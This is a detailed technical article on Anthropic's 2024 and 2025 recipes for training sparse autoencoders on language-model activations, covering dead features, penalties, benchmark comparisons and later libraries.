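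The factor equals 1 when $c=\sqrt{2n/m}$, so a starting length of 0.1 suits an SAE with 200 times as many features as input dimensions. Anthropic's range of 0.05 to 1 covers feature-to-input ratios from 800 down to 2. An SAE with a million features on 512 neurons would need a starting length of about 0.03, which is below that range.

A large initial error produces large gradients, and Anthropic thought that a better initialisation might make gradient clipping unnecessary. But initialisation may not be the only reason clipping is needed. OpenAI's researchers initialised their TopK SAEs differently and still needed clipping to keep training stable at high learning rates on GPT-4, though not on the much smaller GPT-2. They also tried scaling the encoder so that the first reconstructions had the same length as the inputs, which either made no difference or made results slightly worse. This is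 weak evidence about the April recipe, because a TopK SAE activates only *k* features from the start and so avoids most of the accumulation. By January 2025 Anthropic was multiplying the initial encoder by *n*/*m*, which cancels the growth.

The directions of the columns can matter as well as their length. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found that the outputs of attention layers effectively occupy only about 60% of their dimensions, so many randomly chosen directions point largely into space that the data hardly occupy. Among existing SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, those trained on such data had more dead features. Wang and colleagues projected the initial directions onto the part of the space that the data occupy. Combined with a version of Adam for sparse gradients, this cut dead features from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with a million features.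 The April recipe draws its directions from the whole space, but Anthropic reported results for MLP activations and the residual stream (the running sum that passes from layer to layer). Wang and colleagues found that the residual stream and MLP outputs effectively occupy about 90% of their dimensions, so the mismatch there should be much smaller.

### Nine published runs

Anthropic published results for nine SAEs trained on small transformers with one or four layers. Each SAE has 131,072 features and was trained for 200,000 steps with a batch size of 4,096.

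| Where the SAE was trained | λ | L0 | Normalised error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| | 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| | 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 2 | 264.0 | 0.068 | 96.8% |
| | 5 | 69.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| | 10 | 26.5 | 0.185 | 88.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| | 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
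| | 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

"Loss recovered" measures how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. On the usual scale, 100% means the model predicts as well as it does with the real activations, and 0% means it predicts as badly as it does with the activations deleted.

At every site, a higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction, as expected. Despite the input scaling, the same λ gives different sparsity at different sites. At λ = 5, L0 is about 39, 70 and 33 at the three sites. Raising λ from 2 to 10 divides L0 by 5 in the one-layer model but by about 10 in the four-layer MLP. Anyone who needs a particular L0 therefore has to tune λ separately for each site. *SynthSAEBench* automates this with a controller that adjusts λ during training until an L1 SAE reaches its target L0.

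The percentages in the last column overstate the quality of the reconstructions, because deleting the activations harms the model's predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged this about their own figures. OpenAI's largest SAE, with 16 million features, recovered 98.2% by this measure when inserted into GPT-4, but the resulting predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

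### How the team judged a change

The team compared training losses across several values of λ, numbers of features and transformer sizes, on both MLP activations and the residual stream. It welcomed changes that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or that simplified the setup and left the loss about the same. Losses can only be compared at the same λ, because changing λ changes the loss function. Templeton and colleagues report that the team also regularly repeated a standard set of baseline runs, partly to catch changes that had accidentally made training worse. They credit Trenton Bricken with the idea of the decoder-norm-weighted penalty and say that Tom Conerly and Adly Templeton verified that it was an improvement.

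Anthropic advised caution in comparing two SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. In one case, training twice as long with half as many features changed the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%.

L0 counts every active feature equally, however weak it is. In the four-layer MLP run at λ = 5, about 70 features are active on a token, and their activations sum to about 57. If the weakest 21 had an average activation of 0.025, removing them would lower L0 by 30% but the sum by about 0.5, which is less than 1%. A difference in L0 can therefore come almost entirely from activations that hardly affect the reconstruction.

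The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of features times the number of steps, so the two runs in Anthropic's example need the same amount. In the scaling-laws note in the same edition, Jack Lindsey and four colleagues studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between features and steps. They trained SAEs on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer, varied the number of features and steps while holding the other settings fixed, and looked for the lowest loss at each level of compute.

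Templeton and colleagues repeated this kind of analysis on Claude 3 Sonnet. When the compute budget was divided optimally between features and training steps, the loss fell approximately as a power of compute. The optimal numbers of features and steps also grew as powers of compute, with features growing somewhat faster. The best learning rate fell as the budget grew, which is why the recipe's 5 × 10⁻⁵ is only a default.

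### Loss as a proxy for useful features

Judging a training run by its loss assumes that a lower loss means better features. Lindsey and colleagues call the loss a useful proxy but warn that it tracks the usefulness of features imperfectly and may stop doing so at sufficient scale. They chose λ by looking at which values gave the most useful features for later analysis, since it can't be chosen by comparing losses.

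In August 2024 Anthropic developed more direct tests. In one, Claude is given the examples that most strongly activate a feature, along with two nearly identical sentences, and predicts which sentence activates it. In another, Claude picks which of two features a new example belongs to. Scores on these tests roughly followed the loss when the team varied the number of features or the length of training. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the team had a "strong prior" that lower loss meant better features and chose its tests partly because they agreed with the loss.

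The proxy also fails in some clear cases. OpenAI's researchers point out that an extremely wide SAE could reconstruct every vector almost perfectly with a single active feature by placing features densely in every direction. Such an SAE would have learned nothing about structure. They therefore consider it unfair to compare reconstruction error between SAEs of different widths.

Comparing designs by reconstruction can mislead too. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, found that Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of features, separate concepts much better than other designs despite slightly worse reconstruction. They also recover features best in *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known, despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one at a time, improve reconstruction without learning the true features.

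The alternatives, however, are too noisy for fine tuning. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked the *SAEBench* quality measures on four closely related Matryoshka SAEs, each trained from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. On two families of tests, some SAEs scored lower the longer they trained. So Anthropic's 1% rule was a reasonable way to tune one design at a fixed width and λ, where the direct tests would probably have missed the difference, but it was much less suitable for choosing between designs.

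### Dead features and the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs

Anthropic reported fewer than 1% dead features and wrote that it had increased the number of features to "single digit millions without issues". A month later, Templeton and colleagues published three SAEs trained with the recipe on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at λ = 5, using the same test for dead features.

| Features | Dead | Live features |
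|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 12 million |

The claim nearly holds at a million features but fails at four million, which is within the range Anthropic had described as free of issues. The earlier runs may have used smaller transformers, or trained the autoencoders longer relative to their width.

The features that did activate were still useful. One in the largest SAE responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in images as well as text, although the SAE was trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activations for each of four features matched the feature's proposed meaning. Strong activations matched closely and weak ones less so, though the team had picked these four features because they were easy to interpret. Features also affected behaviour. When the team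 fixed a feature for insecure code at five times its highest observed activation, the model under study wrote code with a buffer overflow.

Some of the apparently dead features may just be rare. A feature that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million. For a feature that fires on average once in a million tokens, that chance is below 0.01%, so rarity can explain a 65% death rate only if a very large number of features are extremely rare. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead features, which suggests that they saw most of these features as wasted.

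Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that the problem is inherent in L1 training. When decoder directions overlap strongly, a small change in the input can change which features the ideal sparse solution uses, and a single-layer encoder cannot follow such jumps. Wider SAEs fit more directions into the same space, which could explain why more features died as width increased on Sonnet. However, in their synthetic test with heavily overlapping directions, TopK SAEs did worst, losing over 95% of their features despite having no L1 penalty, which suggests that overlap is a more likely cause than L1. Chaudhry and colleagues also kept decoder columns at length 1 and the learning rate constant, so they did not test the April recipe.

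OpenAI's results suggest that the recipe limits dead features but isn't always enough on its own. For its comparison SAEs on GPT-4, which used ReLU and L1, OpenAI replaced resampling with the April penalty and the gradual rise in λ, and few features died. For its own SAE with 16 million features, it used TopK, an encoder initialized to match the decoder, and AuxK, and only 7% of features were dead. Anthropic's Sonnet SAE with 34 million features had 65% dead, though the comparison is loose because the SAE design and the language model both differ. Even so, the Sonnet results suggest that SAEs with several million features still needed something like AuxK or the ghost grads that Anthropic had just abandoned.

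## Which later work used, changed or replaced the recipe

Many later papers cite the April update, but a citation doesn't show which recipe a team used. *SAEBench* cites the update for its ReLU SAEs but describes the standard design as a plain L1 penalty with normalised decoder columns, as in 2023. However, the *SAEBench* announcement labels the same SAEs "ReLU (Anthropic April Update)", and the trainer of that name in the library the team used doesn't constrain the decoder norms.

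Released weights can't settle the matter either, because a constraint during training and folding afterwards would both give every decoder column length 1. In *Norms of decoder weights*, the user sjgerstner measured the decoder columns of transcoders from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs, and found that all the lengths were within a millionth of 1. (A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts a component's output from its input.)

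Code and stated settings are better evidence. They suggest that outside Anthropic, which used the recipe for its Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, people ran the whole recipe mainly as a baseline for newer designs. Parts of it, such as the input scaling, were used more widely.

### A baseline for newer designs

The SAEBench team used dictionary_learning, an open-source library whose original trainer followed the 2023 recipe, including its resampling. The library's change log, *Releases* (2025), lists an "April Update" trainer as added in version 0.1.0. Pach, Karthik and colleagues published a copy of the library alongside their own code for *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). In that copy, the April trainer uses Anthropic's exact loss, clips gradients at 1 and does no resampling.

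Its defaults differ from Anthropic's. The learning rate is 0.001, twenty times Anthropic's, and decays only if the user enables decay. The default λ is 0.1, but the library scales inputs to a mean squared length of 1. For Gemma 2 2B, where *n* = 2,304, this λ corresponds to about 0.1 × √2,304 = 4.8 under the April scaling, almost the same as Anthropic's 5. According to a comment in the code, the April scaling is a possible fallback when settings do not transfer well between models.

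*SAEBench* compares seven designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK (which fixes the average number of active features across a batch), Gated, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, and P-annealing, which gradually moves from an L1 penalty to one closer to L0. The team trained more than 200 SAEs on middle layers of two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features and target L0 values from 20 to 640. All the designs saw the same data in the same order. The ReLU SAEs did worse than the others on five of the eight measures:

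| Measure | What it tests | Result for ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text from the reconstruction | Worst |
| Feature absorption | Whether general features stay active alongside more specific ones | Behind all other designs |
| RAVEL | Whether one can change one fact about Paris, such as its country, but not its language | Behind all other designs |
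| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few features removes, say, gender from a classifier of professions | Behind all other designs |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting one concept's features leaves classifiers for other concepts intact | Behind all other designs |
| Sparse probing | How well one or a few features identify a labelled concept | Best with a single feature, at L0 above 200 |
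| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes dangerous biology knowledge but little else | Comparable |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict a feature's activity from a description | Not among the five losses |

The win on sparse probing matters little, because scores vary only slightly and researchers typically use L0 values between 20 and 200. The reconstruction deficit is more robust. Most designs are hard to distinguish at L0 values between 100 and 500, but ReLU and P-annealing still perform worse.

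These results are for the April loss under settings that all seven designs shared, so Anthropic's own settings might have given somewhat better results. The learning rate was six times Anthropic's default, and λ reached its full value after about 2% of training instead of 5%. But *SAEBench* notes that Anthropic found in August 2024 that most newer designs performed comparably with one another and better than ReLU.

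The absorption result reversed between two versions of the benchmark. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can use one fewer active feature by building the S direction into the "short" feature and not activating the general feature on that word. This is absorption, and it leaves gaps in the general feature that are hard to predict. In December 2024, when the team still trained its ReLU SAEs with the 2023 recipe, these SAEs seemed to show less absorption than other designs. After the team switched to the April recipe, they showed the most.

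The team blames the earlier result on a high share of dead features. This is plausible because absorption gets worse in wider SAEs of most designs, and an SAE with many dead features is effectively narrower. The reversal is therefore some independent evidence that the April recipe keeps more features alive than its predecessor. It doesn't show which part of the recipe helped, because according to *Releases*, the same version of the library also corrected the old trainer's reconstruction loss, introduced the gradual rise in λ, and made the starting encoder and decoder match.

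*SynthSAEBench* follows the April update for its L1 baseline too. It builds artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The SAEs it trains on them have only 4,096 features, because real language models probably also contain more features than any SAE can learn. λ rises over the first third of training, and then the automatic controller adjusts it. With this gradual rise, the L1 SAEs had no problem with dead features, but Anthropic had seen most dead features in far wider SAEs.

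The L1 SAEs did poorly on every measure in a variant with deeper hierarchies of concepts. But when the strength of each feature varied widely from token to token, their decoder columns matched the true directions better than those of any other design. *SynthSAEBench* doesn't explain this result, which is surprising because the Gated SAE paper argues that an L1 penalty also leads to worse directions.

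### The parts that spread

The sample L1 run in the SAELens documentation is closer to Anthropic's numbers than either benchmark:

| Setting | April 2024 | SAEBench | SynthSAEBench | SAELens sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 200,000 | About 244,000 | About 195,000 | 30,000 |
| Batch size | 2,048 or 4,096 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
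| Learning rate decay | Last 20% | Last 20% | Last third | Last 20% |
| Rise in λ | First 5% | First 2% | First third | First 5% |

The sample still subtracts the decoder bias from the input, which the April recipe had stopped doing. Not all of these values are library defaults. For example, the learning rate stays constant unless the user sets a decay. An earlier version of the SAELens documentation lists L1 with ReLU as the default design, but the newer version calls it a "legacy architecture" and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU for better performance.

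Other groups combined parts of the recipe with newer designs. OpenMOSS, which made the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, documents its library in *Models*. By default, the library scales inputs to a mean length of √*n*, as the April recipe does, and it can fold this scaling into the weights afterwards. It also multiplies each feature's input to the activation function by the feature's decoder norm, then divides the result by that norm. This has no effect with ReLU, but with TopK it can change which features stay active.

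Suppose a TopK SAE can keep only one of two features. Feature A has an activation of 2 and a decoder column of length 1, while feature B has an activation of 1 and a decoder column of length 4. Ranking by activation alone keeps A, even though A adds a vector of length 2 to the reconstruction and B would add one of length 4. Ranking by activation times decoder norm keeps B, because the ranking no longer depends on how training divided a feature's strength between its activation and its decoder column.

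Most TopK training avoids the issue by keeping every column at length 1, as OpenAI did. The TopK trainer in Pach and colleagues' copy of the library keeps much of the 2023 recipe, including the pre-encoder bias and the unit-length columns. But like the April recipe, it starts the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and clips gradients at 1.

A guide by Sam Stevens similarly uses the April input scaling and gradient clipping but resets the columns at every step. Stevens adapts Anthropic's reason for the scaling, writing that it makes the same *k* mean the same thing for models of different sizes. That reason doesn't suit *k* well, because *k* is a number of features, and multiplying all the activations by one constant doesn't change which are largest. OpenMOSS gives a better reason, which is that squared error grows with the square of the activations' size, so scaling makes it easier to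 reuse settings such as the learning rate.

Unit-length columns may have benefits of their own. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* trained SAEs on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, using unit-length columns, matched starting weights and an L2 penalty on the weights. With this combination, SAEs from different random seeds learned much more similar features.

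Anthropic extended its penalty to crosscoders in October 2024. A crosscoder uses one set of features to reconstruct several layers at once, so each feature has a separate decoder column for every layer. The penalty multiplies the feature's activation by the sum of the columns' lengths. If a feature has columns of length 3 and 4 in two layers, the penalty is 7 times the feature's activation, the same as the total for two separate SAE features with those columns and the same activation. Joining the columns into one vector and using its length would give a factor of only 5, which would favor features that spread across layers.

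### Anthropic's January 2025 recipe

In January 2025, Anthropic published a revised recipe for SAEs and crosscoders. It replaced the activation function and the shape of the penalty, but kept the weighting by decoder norms:

| | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU | JumpReLU |
| Penalty on a feature of strength *s* | λ*s* | λ tanh(4*s*) |
| Extra loss for inactive features | None | Small "pre-act" loss |
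| Decoder columns at the start | Length about 0.1 | Length about 0.58 |
| Encoder at the start | Transpose of the decoder | Transpose multiplied by *n*/*m* |
| Encoder bias at the start | Zero | Set so that about 10,000 features are active |
| Batch size | 2,048 or 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Default learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| λ | Rises to 5 over the first 5% | Rises to about 20 over the whole run |
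| Input scaling | Mean length √*n* | Unchanged |
| Gradient clipping | At length 1 | Unchanged |
| Learning rate decay | Last 20% | Unchanged |
| Folding of decoder norms | After training | Unchanged |

Here *s* is the activation multiplied by the decoder norm. Anthropic gives λ as around 10 in one place and recommends 20 in another.

The tanh penalty largely removes shrinkage. If an isolated feature has true strength *a*, training minimises $(a-s)^2+\lambda\tanh(4s)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

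$$a-s = \frac{2\lambda}{\cosh^2(4s)}$$

At λ = 20, the right-hand side is below 0.0001 when *s* = 2, so a feature of strength 10 comes out at almost exactly 10, whereas the April penalty at λ = 5 reduces it to 7.5. Each clearly active feature now adds about λ to the loss, however strong it is, so the total penalty is close to λ times the number of active features. Using the feature lowers the loss only if $a^2$ exceeds λ, so at λ = 20 the SAE leaves isolated features weaker than about 4.5 inactive.

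Anthropic had shelved a tanh penalty in February 2024 because some features fired on more than 10% of tokens. The January note doesn't mention that problem. The learned thresholds or the slower rise in λ may have reduced it, but Anthropic published no test of this.

In a JumpReLU SAE, each feature has a pre-activation *z* (the encoder's weighted sum plus bias) and a learned threshold θ. Because the output jumps at θ, ordinary differentiation gives no useful gradient for the threshold, so training uses an artificial one whenever *z* lies within a window around θ. Anthropic's window has a width of 2, and the gradient can reach all the SAE's weights, while in DeepMind's original method it reaches only the thresholds. The SAELens example of DeepMind's method uses a window of 0.01 on the same input scale, so far fewer activations contribute to the gradient. This may be why SAELens recommends training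 that version on at least 2 billion tokens.

The pre-act loss targets dead features. Writing $N_i$ for the decoder norm of feature *i*, it adds

$$\lambda_P\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i-z_i)\,N_i, \qquad \lambda_P = 3\times10^{-6}$$

This pushes every inactive feature towards its threshold, however far below the threshold it is. The coefficient is tiny because nearly every feature is inactive on nearly every token. (Anthropic's published formula has the activation $f_i$ in place of $z_i$, but $f_i$ is zero for an inactive feature, so it would give no gradient to the encoder of a feature far below its threshold. The term's name also suggests that Anthropic meant $z_i$.) Unlike ghost grads, the method needs no second pass through the SAE. Anthropic found it "extremely helpful", which suggests that the April recipe had needed some treatment for dead features.

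The starting bias serves the same purpose. The January recipe uses a sample of the data to set each bias so that about 10,000 features are active on a token at the start of training, instead of half of all features.

The starting threshold is less clear. Anthropic stores the logarithm of the threshold, *t*, and writes that *t* starts at 0.1, which would make the threshold about 1.1. SAELens starts the threshold itself at 0.1. A rough calculation with random directions, a million features and *n* = 4,096 supports SAELens's value. With a threshold of 0.1, the first reconstruction is about 0.4 times as long as the input, while with 1.1 it is about four times as long.

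λ rises until the last step, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run usually has a higher L0 than the finished SAE and is a poor guide to its final sparsity.

Folding also needs an extra step. Anthropic repeats its April formulas, which multiply a feature's encoder row and bias by its decoder norm $N_i$. This turns $z_i$ into $N_i z_i$, so the threshold has to change as well:

$$\theta_i' = N_i\,\theta_i, \qquad t_i' = t_i+\ln N_i$$

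For example, a feature with a decoder norm of 5, a threshold of 0.1 and a pre-activation of 0.05 is silent. Folding raises the pre-activation to 0.25. If the threshold stays at 0.1, the feature now fires, which changes the SAE's output. If the threshold rises to 0.5, the feature stays silent. With a decoder norm below 1, leaving the threshold unchanged would silence features that should fire. ReLU SAEs don't have this problem because their threshold is zero.

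Folding in an input scale factor *k* while keeping the columns at length 1 also divides the thresholds and biases by *k*. TopK SAEs that store a threshold for use after training can need this step too, and *Releases* records that dictionary_learning added it.

Anthropic had again not tested all its choices separately, but the new recipe has some outside support. In October 2025, Chanin reported in *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* that the recipe seemed to solve all the training problems of DeepMind's version. Changing λ reliably changed L0, as with an L1 SAE, and training did not need a huge number of tokens. In toy models, the SAEs also tended to settle at the correct L0, though less consistently than L1 SAEs. In some settings, they seemed to beat BatchTopK at sparse probing.

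SAELens now offers the tanh penalty and the pre-act loss as options, and OpenMOSS uses Anthropic's window width by default. But *SAEBench* and *SynthSAEBench* have not tested the full January recipe, since both train their JumpReLU SAEs with versions of DeepMind's method.
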